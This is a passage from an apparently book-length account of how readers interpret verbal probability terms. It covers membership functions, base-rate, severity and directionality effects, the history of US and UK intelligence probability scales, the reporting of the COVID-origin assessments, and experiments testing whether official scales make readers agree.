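Asking readers what single number a word means makes their understanding of it look more precise than it is. Someone who says "likely" means 70 per cent would probably also accept 65 or 75. Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues (1986), in *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms*, recorded this vagueness with a membership function, which scores every probability for how well it fits a word. A score of 0 means the probability does not fit at all, 1 means it definitely fits, and scores in between mean it fits to some degree.

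The researchers worked out each person's function from comparisons. A participant saw a phrase and two spinners, wheels of chance divided into sectors, where the size of a sector showed the probability. The participant said which of the two probabilities the phrase described better, and how much better. From many such judgements, the researchers calculated a score for each probability.

The scores below are invented, but they show how two readers might understand "likely".

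| Probability | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A's score | 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Reader B's score | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |

The scores measure how well each percentage fits the phrase, so they do not have to add up to 1. Reader A's 0.7 under 60 per cent means that Reader A considers 60 per cent a fairly good example of "likely", not that there is a 70 per cent chance the writer meant 60.

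One way to reduce a function to a single figure is to multiply each probability by its score, add up the results, and divide by the sum of the scores. For Reader A:

(0.5 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3) ÷ (0.2 + 0.7 + 1 + 0.8 + 0.3) = 2.13 ÷ 3.0 = 0.71

The same calculation for Reader B gives 2.06 ÷ 2.6, or about 0.79. The readers are only eight points apart on this measure, but if the writer meant 60 per cent, Reader A would think "likely" a reasonable choice and Reader B would think it close to a mistake.

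The function also explains why people give different ranges on different occasions. If Reader A counts only probabilities that score at least 0.7, "likely" runs from 60 to 80 per cent, but if she counts all those that score at least 0.2, it runs from 50 to 90 per cent. If she is asked for one number, she says 70, and her recorded answer doesn't show her uncertainty.

The real participants' ranges were often wide. When Wallsten and colleagues asked for the lowest and highest probability that each phrase could mean, the typical width was about 10 points for "almost certain" and "almost impossible", and more than 50 for "possible". Each range came from one person, so these widths don't include disagreement between people. The functions also predicted other answers by the same people, such as which of two phrases they would choose for a given spinner, so they seem to capture something real about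 how people understand the words.

Budescu and Wallsten found in a 1990 experiment that the functions differed in shape as well as position. For "unlikely", 67 per cent of the functions had a single peak, and 25 per cent only fell as the probability rose. For a reader whose function only falls, 1 per cent is a better example of "unlikely" than 20 per cent. That reader is already close to a dismissive reading without having misunderstood the word, since "unlikely" can mean 1 per cent. Some of the falling functions may have had a peak that the researchers missed because they tested too few probabilities near zero.

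In the same experiment, one participant saw a spinner and described the chances in words. A second, who could not see the spinner, used the description to bid for a gamble. The second participant generally took the words to mean a probability closer to 50 per cent than the first had intended. This could explain why Wark's policy officers, who receive estimates, gave lower numbers than analysts for words at the top of the scale. If so, the officers should also have given higher numbers than analysts for "unlikely", but Wark found no sign of that.

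### The reader's own expectations

Readers usually know something about the subject before they open the report. They give the same probability word a higher number if they think the event it describes is of a common kind than if they think it is rare. Psychologists call this the base-rate effect. The base rate is how often such events happen, or how often the reader believes they do.

In 1986, Thomas Wallsten, Samuel Fillenbaum and James Cox showed that the meaning of "chance" varied with the event it described, even for weather forecasters, who might have been expected to read it consistently. Budescu and Wallsten explain that the US National Weather Service fixed the meanings of its words for rain. Forecasters could use "slight chance" only for 10 or 20 per cent, "chance" only for 30, 40 or 50, and "likely" only for 60 or 70. The experimenters gave forecasters medical statements that used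 "chance". When the statement was about a footballer's twisted ankle being sprained rather than broken, the forecasters took "chance" to mean 39 per cent on average. When it was about life-threatening effects from a flu shot, they took it to mean 18 per cent, which in a rain forecast would have been a "slight chance".

The Weather Service had defined "chance" for rain, but the forecasters dropped the definition when the subject was medicine. Budescu and Wallsten conclude that "meanings cannot be legislated", which is broader than the experiment supports. It doesn't show whether the forecasters would have kept to the definition for rain, or whether readers of an intelligence report keep to a definition printed inside it.

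A second experiment measured the size of the effect. People gave "probable" a higher number when it referred to snow in the North Carolina mountains in December than in October. Across nine expressions, the numbers averaged more than 11 points higher for common events than for rare ones. The difference was larger for words such as "likely" and "possible" than for low-probability words such as "improbable". A later study by Shapiro and Wallsten found a base-rate effect for numerical expressions too.

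The number of possible outcomes matters for a similar reason. Readers treat 50 per cent as neutral when an event is one of two possible outcomes, and 25 per cent as neutral when it is one of four. In experiments by Tsao and Wallsten, the probability that best fitted "even chance" fell from about 50 per cent to 25 per cent when the number of outcomes rose from two to four. "Likely" may therefore convey a lower probability in a paper that gives three scenarios for a country's future than in one that considers only whether the government will fall.

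A minister who has good reason to think invasions are rare should take that into account when deciding what to do. But a minister who also uses that belief to interpret the agency's word no longer knows what the agency thinks, and may count the same evidence twice, because the analysts probably considered how rare invasions are before they chose the word. A danger without precedent has no record from which to take a base rate, so each reader supplies one. A sceptic and a worrier can then take different numbers from the same sentence, each believing that the number is the writer's.

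### The severity effect

Elke Weber and Denis Hilton (1990) tested whether people interpret probability phrases differently when the outcome is worse. In three experiments, people read medical scenarios, assigned numbers to the probability phrases in them, and judged how serious and how common each condition was. On average, they gave the same phrase a higher number when the consequences were more severe.

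Serious illnesses are usually rarer than mild ones, which makes this severity effect hard to separate from the base-rate effect. Suppose a doctor tells one patient that an ulcer is "possible" and another that stomach cancer is. The cancer's severity should raise the second patient's probability estimate, but its rarity should lower it, and the experimenter sees only the net result. In 1991, Jon Merz and colleagues found that people gave lower probabilities for some expressions when the outcome was more severe, and Budescu and Wallsten think the rarity of serious outcomes can explain this. In another study that year, cancer patients reading about the side effects of blood transfusion responded similarly to a phrase whether it described illness or death.

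Researchers can separate the effects of severity and rarity by comparing outcomes that are equally common but not equally bad. Jean-François Bonnefon and Gaëlle Villejoubert (2006) compared pairs such as deafness and insomnia, and found that people took "possible" to mean a higher likelihood for deafness. Ulmer and colleagues also list a 2011 study by Adam Harris and Adam Corner among those that controlled for base rates and found that people gave higher numbers for worse outcomes. Severity seems to have its own effect, although rarity may cancel it in ordinary cases.

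One explanation for why severity makes an event seem more likely is that readers allow for tact. A doctor who thinks a tumour is probably malignant may tell the patient that it is "possibly" malignant, and Teigen notes that patients often recognise such understatements. A patient who takes "possibly" to mean "probably" has then understood the doctor correctly. But an intelligence analyst may write "possibly" because the evidence supports nothing stronger, and a reader who makes the same correction will overestimate the probability the analyst meant. Readers may also reasonably suspect exaggeration, since a writer who wants the public to take a danger seriously has a motive to choose strong words.

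In 1991, Mullet and Rivet gave children and adolescents 24 French expressions about a pupil's chances in school. On average, the participants read the same expression as more likely when it referred to passing than to failing, so readers do not always assign a higher probability to bad news. The severity studies did not test this difference between good and bad outcomes, because they compared bad outcomes with worse ones. Most of them used medical scenarios, so they are only indirect evidence of how an official would read a warning of war.

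### "A small chance" and "unlikely"

In the 1980s Teigen began to study the negative slant that Kent had noticed in "improbable", and he and Brun tested it in a series of experiments. They call such a slant directionality. It is positive in phrases that draw attention to the event happening, such as "a chance" or "possible", and negative in phrases that draw attention to the event not happening, such as "unlikely" or "uncertain". Directionality does not depend on whether the event is good or bad, so "It is unlikely that you have been infected" has negative directionality even though it is good news.

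In their main test, published in 1995, people completed a sentence with a reason. People explaining why a tennis player has "a chance" of winning write that she is strong and skilful, while those explaining why it is "uncertain" that she will win write about her opponent. For most phrases, almost everyone gives reasons that point the same way, either for or against the outcome, and researchers have found this pattern in English, Norwegian, French, Chinese and Japanese. Low-probability phrases can point either way, so directionality is not just another measure of how probable something sounds.

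In a 1999 experiment, Teigen and Brun then tested whether directionality affects advice. Participants read about Marianne, a migraine patient considering a new and controversial treatment. Nearly all of those who read that there was "some possibility" it would help said she should try it, compared with about a third of those who read that it was "quite uncertain" it would help. People took both phrases to mean a probability of about 30 to 35 per cent. In a third group, which received only a number, 58 per cent recommended the treatment.

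This was advice to a fictional patient, and officials with time to discuss a decision may be harder to sway. But they would first have to notice the problem, which comparing numbers would not reveal. If the members of Kent's board had all agreed on 30 per cent, they could still have steered the State Department towards opposite conclusions, depending on whether they wrote "some possibility of an attack" or "an attack is quite uncertain".

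More recent experiments tested the pair of phrases that matters most for warnings. In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025) asked 301 UK residents about a possible flood and other climate events. Participants estimated the probability a phrase conveyed, and chose whether the sentence fitted better with a reason why the flood would happen or a reason why it wouldn't.

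| Phrase | Average probability | Chose a reason against the flood |
|---|---|---|
| It is unlikely | 18.7% | 91% |
| The likelihood is low | 17.7% | 86% |
| There is a small probability | 15.1% | 43% |
| There is a small possibility | 15.3% | 21% |

The average for "unlikely" was, if anything, slightly higher than for "a small possibility", yet nine in ten people thought of reasons why the flood would not come. "A small probability" was more ambiguous, perhaps because some readers focused on "small" and others on "probability". Further experiments that included "a small chance" gave similar results.

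The phrases also led people to imagine different events. In a second experiment, 481 participants saw a graph of how many climate models predicted each amount of sea-level rise, then completed a forecast by choosing an amount. When the forecast began "it is unlikely", 60 per cent chose an amount that no model had predicted, compared with 11 per cent when it began "there is a small possibility". Many readers therefore used "unlikely" for outcomes that the evidence did not support at all, which is very close to treating a low likelihood as none.

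Directionality can change what people do as well as what they think. Juanchich and colleagues cite an earlier study in which players of a computer game were less likely to evacuate an area when they read that a landslide was "unlikely" than when they read that it had "a small probability". Directionality affects worry less consistently. In an experiment with 802 people, the wording of a forecast of 3°C of warming changed whether they focused on the warming happening or not happening, but not how concerned they felt.

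Speakers do choose their wording to hint at something, so readers have some reason to look for a hint in it. According to Teigen, people tend to call an event "probable" when its estimated chance has risen from 30 per cent to 60, and "not certain" when it has fallen from 90 to 60. A reader may therefore infer from "unlikely" that the danger is smaller than somebody had feared, and from "a small chance" that it is larger than somebody had assumed. But the analyst may have intended neither, and may have written "unlikely" only because her agency's list has no other word for 30 per cent.

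## How the US and UK adopted official scales, 1976 to 2025

American intelligence agencies had no common list tying analysts' probability words to numbers until 2015, 51 years after Kent published his chart. One of the agencies had already tried percentages and given them up. Britain's list began with its defence analysts in the early 2000s, and the current version dates from March 2025.

### The 1976 percentages trial

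One agency, the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), did officially adopt Kent's chart. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014), a history of American efforts to express uncertainty, quotes Kent recalling that DIA printed the chart inside the cover of its estimates and used the vocabulary rigorously under General Daniel Graham, who had once worked for him. *Estimative Language, Then and Now* (2008) describes a chart of this kind in a December 1974 DIA estimate of China's strategic forces.

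Some Pentagon readers still found the words too vague. Robert Ellsworth, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, repeatedly complained about phrases such as "it is believed". Anthony Cordesman, who worked for him, wrote in October 1975 that readers too often had "no way of knowing the reliability of the data". Graham and General Samuel Wilson, who took over DIA in May 1976, shared their frustration. Decades later, Wilson told Marchio that if the weatherman could use numbers, intelligence analysts could do better too.

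In January 1976 DIA began using percentages in selected notices, appraisals and estimates to show the probability that a judgement was valid. It added a letter for the analyst's confidence in the sources: A for high, B for medium and C for low. Readers could therefore see when a judgement was probably right but rested on poor sources. The letters covered only part of analytic confidence, because they graded the sources and not the reasoning.

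At the end of the trial, DIA questioned 750 readers of the notices and received 128 replies (17 per cent). Most of those who replied favoured the percentages, which they said increased their confidence in the information and in DIA's judgement. They showed little enthusiasm for the letters. The survey measured readers' satisfaction, not the accuracy of the percentages. Don Mathis, an analyst who wrote some of the notices, told Marchio that the percentages "did not always work well". He blamed poor training in some cases, and the failure to track the judgements' accuracy consistently.

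DIA went ahead anyway, and from July 1976 it dropped the letters and put a percentage on every major judgement in its notices. The practice lasted until at least August 1977 and probably continued in some form for two or more years after that. Pentagon officials praised it, according to a budget office report of May 1978. DIA also arranged courses in probability for its staff. One CIA employee who completed such a course found no support in his office for applying any of it to political analysis.

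Marchio found no document that settles why the percentages stopped. He gives most weight to the departure of their sponsors, Ellsworth in January 1977 and Wilson seven months later. Few other people wanted them. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence interviewed 97 producers and consumers of intelligence for a 1977 study, and concluded that "probably" and "likely" seemed satisfactory, though they "do not convey the same meaning to all readers". Some analysts also feared that percentages would look more precise than the evidence allowed, an objection that officials still make.

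In 1982 a national intelligence officer sent Kent's essay to the chairman of the National Intelligence Council with a note that the "poets" seemed to be on top again. A few teams continued to invent their own scales, but a reader could not apply one team's scale to the next paper. A 1983 estimate of the Soviet space programme had five steps, from "very low" (less than 10 per cent) to "very high" (more than 90). At least four estimates between 1992 and 1994, on subjects including Croatia, Iraq and Russia, gave odds or percentages for key judgements.

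### The words in 120 estimates

Kesselman (2008), in *Verbal probability expressions in national intelligence estimates*, counted how often 50 expressions appeared in the key judgements of 120 NIEs, 20 from each decade from the 1950s to the 2000s. The most common by far was "will", as in "X will happen", which appeared 717 times, or about six times per estimate. Its use did not vary significantly from decade to decade.

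In *Saying One Thing And Doing Another*, Wheaton (2008) compared this result with a remark by Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA. Hayden had told investment bankers that intelligence deals with ambiguous and hidden subjects, and that analysts "cannot claim certainty for our judgments". Anyone who read "will" literally would think analysts had claimed certainty hundreds of times. A former analyst who had contributed to NIEs in the 1990s replied to Wheaton that he and his colleagues had felt obliged to give customers a clear-cut best guess, however muddled the information. By his account, "will" often meant something like "probably", and readers could not tell when it did.

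The count cannot separate these best guesses from safe predictions, such as that a large army will still exist next year. It still shows a limit of any official scale, which can define "likely" but cannot clarify a sentence in which the analyst used no probability word.

Kesselman also looked for the nine expressions that the National Intelligence Council had recently approved. Wheaton reports that analysts had relied on two of them, "probably" and "likely", and had rarely or never used the others. These two words are synonyms on today's US scale, so for nearly 60 years, when American estimators used a word from what became the approved list, they mostly expressed the same level of probability.

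### Iraq and the 2004 reform act

The pressure for a common standard came from a failure in the use of confidence levels, a subject Kent's essay had left out. In October 2002, five months before the invasion of Iraq, the National Intelligence Council issued an NIE on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction that sorted selected judgements into high, moderate and low confidence. The 2019 National Intelligence University paper on confidence levels, which ODNI (2024) released, lists this NIE among several estimates of the period that never explained what those levels meant.

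The estimate assigned high confidence to the false judgement that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons. It assigned moderate confidence to the judgement that Iraq was "likely" to have a nuclear weapon by 2007 to 2009, without explaining what either term meant. Under low confidence it listed questions, such as when Saddam Hussein would use his weapons, although a confidence level can only apply to a judgement. Definitions would not have corrected the evidence, but they might have forced the drafters to say which judgements rested on good sources and which on assumption.

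The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 requires officials to evaluate whether intelligence products "properly caveat and express uncertainties or confidence in analytic judgments". In March 2005 a presidential commission on the Iraq intelligence failure found that analysts had not adequately stated the basis for their most critical judgements or their assumptions.

The National Intelligence Council then began printing an explanatory box, "What We Mean When We Say", in its estimates. In the text, which Marchio reproduces, "probably", "likely", "very likely" and "almost certainly" all indicate a better than even chance. "Unlikely" and "remote" indicate a less than even chance but do not mean that the event will not happen. A small chart put the terms in order but gave no numbers.

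Two of the box's definitions depart from a simple scale of likelihood. "Might" is for cases in which analysts cannot assess the likelihood, much like Kent's plain "possible". "We cannot rule out" is for an unlikely or remote event whose consequences are serious enough to mention, but a reader who has not studied the box may think the analysts consider the event fairly probable.

### Intelligence Community Directive 203

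ODNI turned the act's requirement into a rule for all the agencies on 21 June 2007, in the first version of Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 203. The directive required analysts to state their level of confidence and explain the basis for it, but did not define confidence or distinguish it from likelihood. Most agencies adopted the Council's three levels but disagreed about how to choose between them, according to the university's paper. All of them put the quality of the sources first. Some also considered how many assumptions the analysts had made, how hard the question was, or whether an adversary might be deceiving them. As a result, two agencies could both follow the directive but mean different things by "moderate confidence".

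ODNI staff drafted standards for expressing uncertainty in 2007 and 2008, but nobody approved them. The numerical scale first appeared in the second version of ICD 203, which James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, signed on 2 January 2015. The directive gives two sets of seven terms, one running from "almost no chance" to "almost certain" and the other from "remote" to "nearly certain". Each pair of terms shares a percentage range. ODNI strongly encourages analysts not to mix the two sets. If they do, they must add a disclaimer that paired terms, such as "likely" and "probable", indicate the same probability.

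The directive does not make clear whether analysts may use percentages instead of words. While ODNI was still revising it, Marchio reported a proposal to allow either. The final text requires analysts to use "one of the following sets of terms", then prints two rows of words above a row of percentages. The percentages could be a third set, or they could only show what the words mean. *German Intel Assessment Compared to US Agencies*, by Gilles Demaneuf, a commentator on the COVID-19 origin debate, treats them as a third set, which the wording permits.

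ODNI has amended the directive twice since 2015 without changing the scale. The first amendment, from late 2022, carried out a memorandum of 22 August that year and gave a larger role to the official who handles complaints about analytic standards. The second, of June 2023, requires agencies to train analysts in the standards every year. A bill in the 2021–22 US Congress had contained a similar training requirement. The Defense Department's Office of Inspector General (2023) found that newly hired analysts at US Cyber Command and three military intelligence centres had received no training in ICD 203 during the pandemic. An analyst without this training may write "unlikely" with no range in mind, which would mislead a reader who looks up the official range.

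### Britain's Yardstick

Iraq led to reform in Britain too. Lord Butler's 2004 review of the intelligence on Iraqi weapons noted that some readers saw important distinctions between phrases such as "we judge" and "we assess". Others told the review that no glossary existed and that drafters used natural language. Goodman and Omand recount in *What Analysts Need to Understand* that Butler called for more analysts and for analysis to become a recognised specialism. Omand, then the government's intelligence and security coordinator, led the reforms, which created a new post in the Cabinet Office, the professional head of intelligence analysis. The postholder's office (PHIA) is now responsible for the Probability Yardstick.

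The idea of a yardstick was older than the post, or about as old. UK Defence Intelligence (2023), the Ministry of Defence's analytic arm, says that it developed one in the early 2000s and that the whole UK assessment community now uses an updated form. The ministry has not always kept to a single scale. Foreknowledge (2012), a magazine, printed a Ministry of Defence scale with only four bands:

| Expression | Probability |
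|---|---|
| Will | more than 90% |
| Likely, probably | 60–90% |
| May, possibly | 10–60% |
| Unlikely, improbable | less than 10% |

This scale gave a range for "will", the most common word in the estimates Kesselman studied. But its range for "possibly" covered half of all probabilities, and its range for "unlikely" stopped at 10 per cent. The current Yardstick starts "unlikely" at about 25 per cent, so an official who remembered the old scale would read the word as a much lower probability than the analyst means.

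The UK government published the current version on 24 March 2025, together with its *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* (2025). Under these standards, analysts should use the Yardstick and explain any other probability language they choose. A judgement should contain a hypothesis, a verbal probability and a timeframe, so that events can prove it wrong. The timeframe removes the vagueness Wark found in phrases such as "next few years". The guidance also advises against sentences such as "if X were to occur then Y might happen", which suggest a judgement without making one.

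The UK government chose the Yardstick's terms and ranges to match an average reader's understanding as closely as possible. The match is imperfect for at least one word. The UK residents in Juanchich and colleagues' study put "unlikely" at about 19 per cent, which is in the Yardstick's range for "highly unlikely".

### Four scales side by side

Other bodies have their own scales. NATO's intelligence doctrine has five bands. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, uses seven main terms.

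| US (ICD 203) | UK (Probability Yardstick) | NATO | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote: 1–5% | Remote chance: above 0 to about 5% | Highly unlikely: below 10% | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: about 10–20% | – | Very unlikely: 0–10% |
| Unlikely, improbable: 20–45% | Unlikely: about 25–35% | Unlikely: 10–40% | Unlikely: 0–33% |
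| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: about 40% to below 50% | Even chance: 40–60% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
| Likely, probable: 55–80% | Likely, probable: about 55–75% | Likely: 60–90% | Likely: 66–100% |
| Very likely, highly probable: 80–95% | Highly likely: about 80–90% | – | Very likely: 90–100% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: about 95% to below 100% | Highly likely: above 90% | Virtually certain: 99–100% |

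The IPCC's ranges overlap, because "likely" means at least 66 per cent and so includes everything that is "very likely". IPCC authors normally choose the narrowest term that fits, and they can use additional terms, such as "extremely unlikely" for 0–5 per cent. The three intelligence scales give each term a separate range.

Applying the scales to particular probabilities brings out the differences. In the next table, the IPCC column gives the narrowest of its main terms.

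| Probability | US | UK | NATO | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | no term | remote chance | highly unlikely | exceptionally unlikely |
| 3% | almost no chance | remote chance | highly unlikely | very unlikely |
| 22% | unlikely | no term (between highly unlikely and unlikely) | unlikely | unlikely |
| 30% | unlikely | unlikely | unlikely | unlikely |
| 45% | unlikely or roughly even chance | realistic possibility | even chance | about as likely as not |
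| 50% | roughly even chance | no term (between realistic possibility and likely) | even chance | about as likely as not |
| 78% | likely | no term (between likely and highly likely) | likely | likely |

Only 30 per cent has the same word on all four scales. At 45 per cent two US bands meet, so the analyst may choose "unlikely", which sounds negative, or "roughly even chance", which sounds balanced.

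The Yardstick deliberately leaves six gaps between its bands, each about five points wide, which together take up almost a third of the scale. UK Defence Intelligence explains that a continuous scale would give a false impression of accuracy. That is reasonable for 22 or 78 per cent, since few analysts can tell 22 per cent from 25, and they can round to the nearest band. The gap at 50 per cent is harder to defend, because an analyst may well conclude that a ceasefire is as likely to hold as to collapse. She then has to lean one way or write "an even chance" and explain it.

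"Realistic possibility" is also unusual because it attaches an adjective to "possibility", which Kent's first rule prohibited, and because it points the reader towards the event happening. If analysts in London and Washington both put the chance of a coup at 42 per cent, the British paper will call it "a realistic possibility" and the American one will call it "unlikely". The labels differ in directionality, so they may lead readers to opposite conclusions even though the estimates are the same.

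The same label can also mean different things within one alliance. A British analyst who writes "highly likely" for the Cabinet means about 80–90 per cent. In a NATO paper the same words mean more than 90 per cent, and an 85 per cent chance is "likely".

All four scales are crudest at the bottom, where the differences in actual risk are largest. The US bands start at 1 per cent, so an analyst who puts a danger at 0.1 per cent has no approved word for it. If she uses "remote", a reader who consults the scale will take the danger to be at least ten times greater than she meant. The UK's "remote chance" covers everything from just above zero to about 5 per cent, so a 3 per cent danger and a one-in-a-million danger get the same term. If the event would kill a million people, the expected number of deaths is 30,000 in the first case and one in the second. The IPCC's "exceptionally unlikely" covers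 only 1 per cent and below, but still doesn't separate one in a thousand from one in a million.

This matters little for most intelligence questions, because analysts rarely have evidence that could distinguish between such small chances, but it matters a great deal for rare disasters. A government might reasonably spend billions guarding against a 3 per cent chance of disaster and nothing on a one-in-a-million chance.

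### Why confidence gets its own sentence

The two countries use the same three confidence levels. The National Intelligence Council's box ties high confidence to high-quality information or to an issue that permits a solid judgement, and low confidence to information that is questionable, fragmentary or poorly corroborated. British analysts must also briefly state where the remaining uncertainty comes from, what effect it has and, where appropriate, how they could reduce it. The UK government adds that the rating can show how easily a judgement could change. On this reading, when the next good source reports, a 60 per cent judgement with high confidence will probably stay near 60, while one with low confidence could fall to 30 or rise to 90.

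ICD 203 bars putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. The rule came from complaints by senior readers. In 2013 Robert Cardillo, a deputy director of national intelligence, told writers for the National Intelligence Council and the President's daily briefing to put the two in separate statements. In 2015 ICD 203 extended the rule to every agency.

The rule prevents ambiguous sentences such as this made-up one: "We have low confidence that the rebels will probably attack." The writer may mean that an attack is 55–80 per cent likely and that the evidence is thin. A reader may think the writer doubts "probably" and would put the chance lower, or even that an attack is improbable. Using two sentences removes the ambiguity: "The rebels will probably attack. We have low confidence in this judgement because it rests on one untested source."

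Separate sentences did not end the confusion. The university's paper notes that most products seemed to default to "moderate", which gives readers very little information. Agencies were still issuing new guidance in December 2018. The paper asks readers whether the intelligence agencies should tighten, rebuild, replace or keep the system.

### The origin of COVID-19

The American assessments of COVID-19's origin exposed a very large public to this vocabulary. On 25 January 2025 the CIA released a new judgement on whether the virus had spread naturally from animals or escaped through research. A spokesperson said in a statement printed by CBS News that the agency "assesses with low confidence" that a research-related origin "is more likely than a natural origin", and that both "remain plausible".

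The first sentence combines a confidence level with a likelihood, which ICD 203 forbids in analytic products. A press statement may not count as an analytic product, but it was the version most people saw. The phrase "more likely than" is also vague and appears on no official scale. If the two origins are the only candidates, it means any probability above 50 per cent, which on the US scale could be "roughly even chance", "likely" or something stronger.

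Fortune (2025) explained the statement correctly: the agency thought a laboratory origin more likely, but its low confidence suggested that the evidence was deficient, inconclusive or contradictory. Other outlets changed the likelihood. HealthDay's *CIA Now Backs Lab Leak Theory for COVID-19, but Confidence Remains Low* (2025) quoted the full sentence, but its opening called a lab leak "the likely origin". "More likely" can mean a probability of 51 per cent, which is too low to count as "likely" on the US scale. The Daily Mail's headline announced that COVID "DID come from Chinese lab". Science Feedback, a fact-checking site, ruled that this misrepresented the agency's conclusion. The headline presented a judgement above 50 per cent as a certainty and ignored the confidence level. A reader who doubted the lab-leak theory could make the opposite mistake and take "low confidence" to mean that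 the CIA thought a lab leak improbable.

Comparisons between agencies can also confuse probability with confidence. According to *German Intel Assessment Compared to US Agencies*, the FBI judged a laboratory accident most likely with moderate confidence, and the Energy Department later reached the same view with low confidence. Four other US agencies had favoured a natural origin, also with low confidence. These labels don't show that the FBI thought an accident more probable than the Energy Department did, because both could have put it at 60 per cent and differed only over the quality of the evidence. Demaneuf carefully separates the two measures but still treats "most likely" as equivalent to "likely" on the official scale, although an agency could call one of two origins "most likely" at 51 per cent.

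Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, instead put the likelihood of a research accident at 80–95 per cent once it included classified information. Demaneuf found no clear confidence level in the German press coverage, so readers could see the likelihood but not how firmly it was supported.

Vague wording was only part of the problem. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025), a web page subtitled "The True Origins of Covid-19", presents as settled what the CIA had called one of two plausible explanations, although the White House could have consulted the agency. The Washington Examiner's *Gabbard accuses Fauci of steering spy agencies away from lab leak theory* reported that in June 2026 the Director of National Intelligence was still disputing how the agencies had reached their views, a dispute that no probability scale could resolve. But the CIA could have removed one source of confusion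 by following the rule for analysts and writing, "A research-related origin is likely. We have low confidence in this judgement because the available reporting is incomplete." If it thought the chance was only 52 per cent, it would have had to write "roughly even chance".

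## Do the official scales make readers agree? Tests from 2009 to 2026

An official scale defines what analysts mean by a word, but it helps readers only if they use it. Someone who sees "unlikely" in an American intelligence assessment can look up the range (20–45 per cent) or rely on her own sense of the word. Since 2009, psychologists have given official scales to thousands of people and measured how closely their interpretations matched the scales. Readers mostly rely on their own sense of a word unless the numbers are next to it in the sentence.

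### Climate forecasts

In 2009 David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por tested the IPCC's scale for climate science. Participants read sentences from IPCC reports and gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability each word conveyed. Some had no guidance, some could consult the IPCC's table of words and percentages, and some saw the percentages inside the sentence, as in "very likely (90% chance or greater)". Those who saw the percentages in the sentence gave estimates closest to the official meanings.

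Budescu and his colleagues repeated the experiment with a representative American sample in 2012, and with samples from 24 countries, in 17 languages, in 2014. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports the results as consistency rates, meaning the share of readers' best estimates that fall inside the official band. In 2012 the rate was 21 per cent for people without guidance, 19 per cent for those who could consult the table, and 30 per cent for those who saw the numbers in the sentence. In 2014 it was 27 per cent for readers with a link to the table and 40 per cent for those who saw the numbers in the sentence.

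The table hardly helped because few people looked at it. In the 2014 study, participants opened it about one time in eight. Most best estimates missed the band even when the sentence contained the numbers, which is harder to explain. The confusing overlap between the IPCC's bands is probably not the reason. A reader who assumes that "likely" stops at 90 per cent, where "very likely" begins, would probably give a best estimate of around 78 per cent, which is still inside the band.

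The notation may be part of the problem. Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's answers clustered less around 50 per cent when they read "0–33%" than when they read "<33%". Budescu and his colleagues found that interpretations also varied with readers' political ideology and beliefs about climate change, so some participants may have given their own probability for a heat wave instead of the IPCC's. In the 2012 study, the average best estimate was 44 per cent for "unlikely" and 54 per cent for "likely". Both averages fall outside the official bands, and they are only 10 points apart, while the bands are separated by 33 points.

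### Sentences from intelligence reports

Wintle and colleagues ran a similar test on the US intelligence scale, whose bands do not overlap. They recruited 924 members of the public, about half from Australia and only 3 per cent from the United States. Each participant read eight sentences from recent US intelligence reports, two for each of the terms "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" and "very likely". In one, the analysts wrote that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate.

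The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four formats. One group saw the sentences without guidance. Another could click a link that opened the full scale in a new window. A third could hover over the word to see the band in a tooltip (a small pop-up box). In a pilot, only 4 of 12 people noticed the tooltip, so the researchers added instructions about it. The last group saw the band in brackets after the word, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)".

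After each sentence, participants gave their lowest, best and highest estimates of the probability its authors meant. Wintle and colleagues measured how far each person's range overlapped with the official band by dividing the width of the overlap by the total width the two ranges covered.

Suppose a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15 per cent. The official band is 5–20 per cent, so the two ranges share the 10 points from 5 to 15. Together they cover the 19 points from 1 to 20.

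10 ÷ 19 = 0.526, or about 53%

The score is negative when a reader's range lies entirely outside the official band, and it reflects the size of the gap. A reader who takes "very unlikely" to mean 25–40 per cent starts 5 points above the top of the official band of 5–20 per cent, and the two ranges together span 35 points, from 5 to 40. Her score is −5 ÷ 35, or about −14 per cent.

People without guidance had an average overlap of 32 per cent. The link raised it to 39 per cent, the tooltip to 40 and the brackets to 66. Only the brackets made a large difference because, much as in the climate studies, people often didn't check the meanings when they had to look them up. Of the people with the link, 47 per cent clicked it, and they looked up an average of two words out of eight. Of those with the tooltip, 46 per cent reported using it, for an average of four or five of the eight sentences. Among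 people who used these aids at least once, overlap was still only 44 per cent for the link and 49 per cent for the tooltip, probably because they too read many sentences without checking.

Participants had the most trouble with "unlikely" in every format. Their best estimates for it varied much more than those for "likely", with standard deviations of about 21 and 13 points respectively. The average estimate for "unlikely" was 29 per cent, inside the official band but near the bottom. An analyst can use the same word for a 40 per cent chance, so a reader can agree with the scale and still think the danger is considerably smaller than the analyst meant. This is a mild form of dismissive reading. Brackets would help this reader only if she noticed that the band goes up to 45 per cent.

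People who were better with numbers followed the scale more closely, though the correlation was moderate (0.25). Education made no detectable difference. The participants were members of the public, and most had probably never seen the scale before, so these results don't show how a minister who sees it every week would read it.

### Is it wrong to be more precise than the scale?

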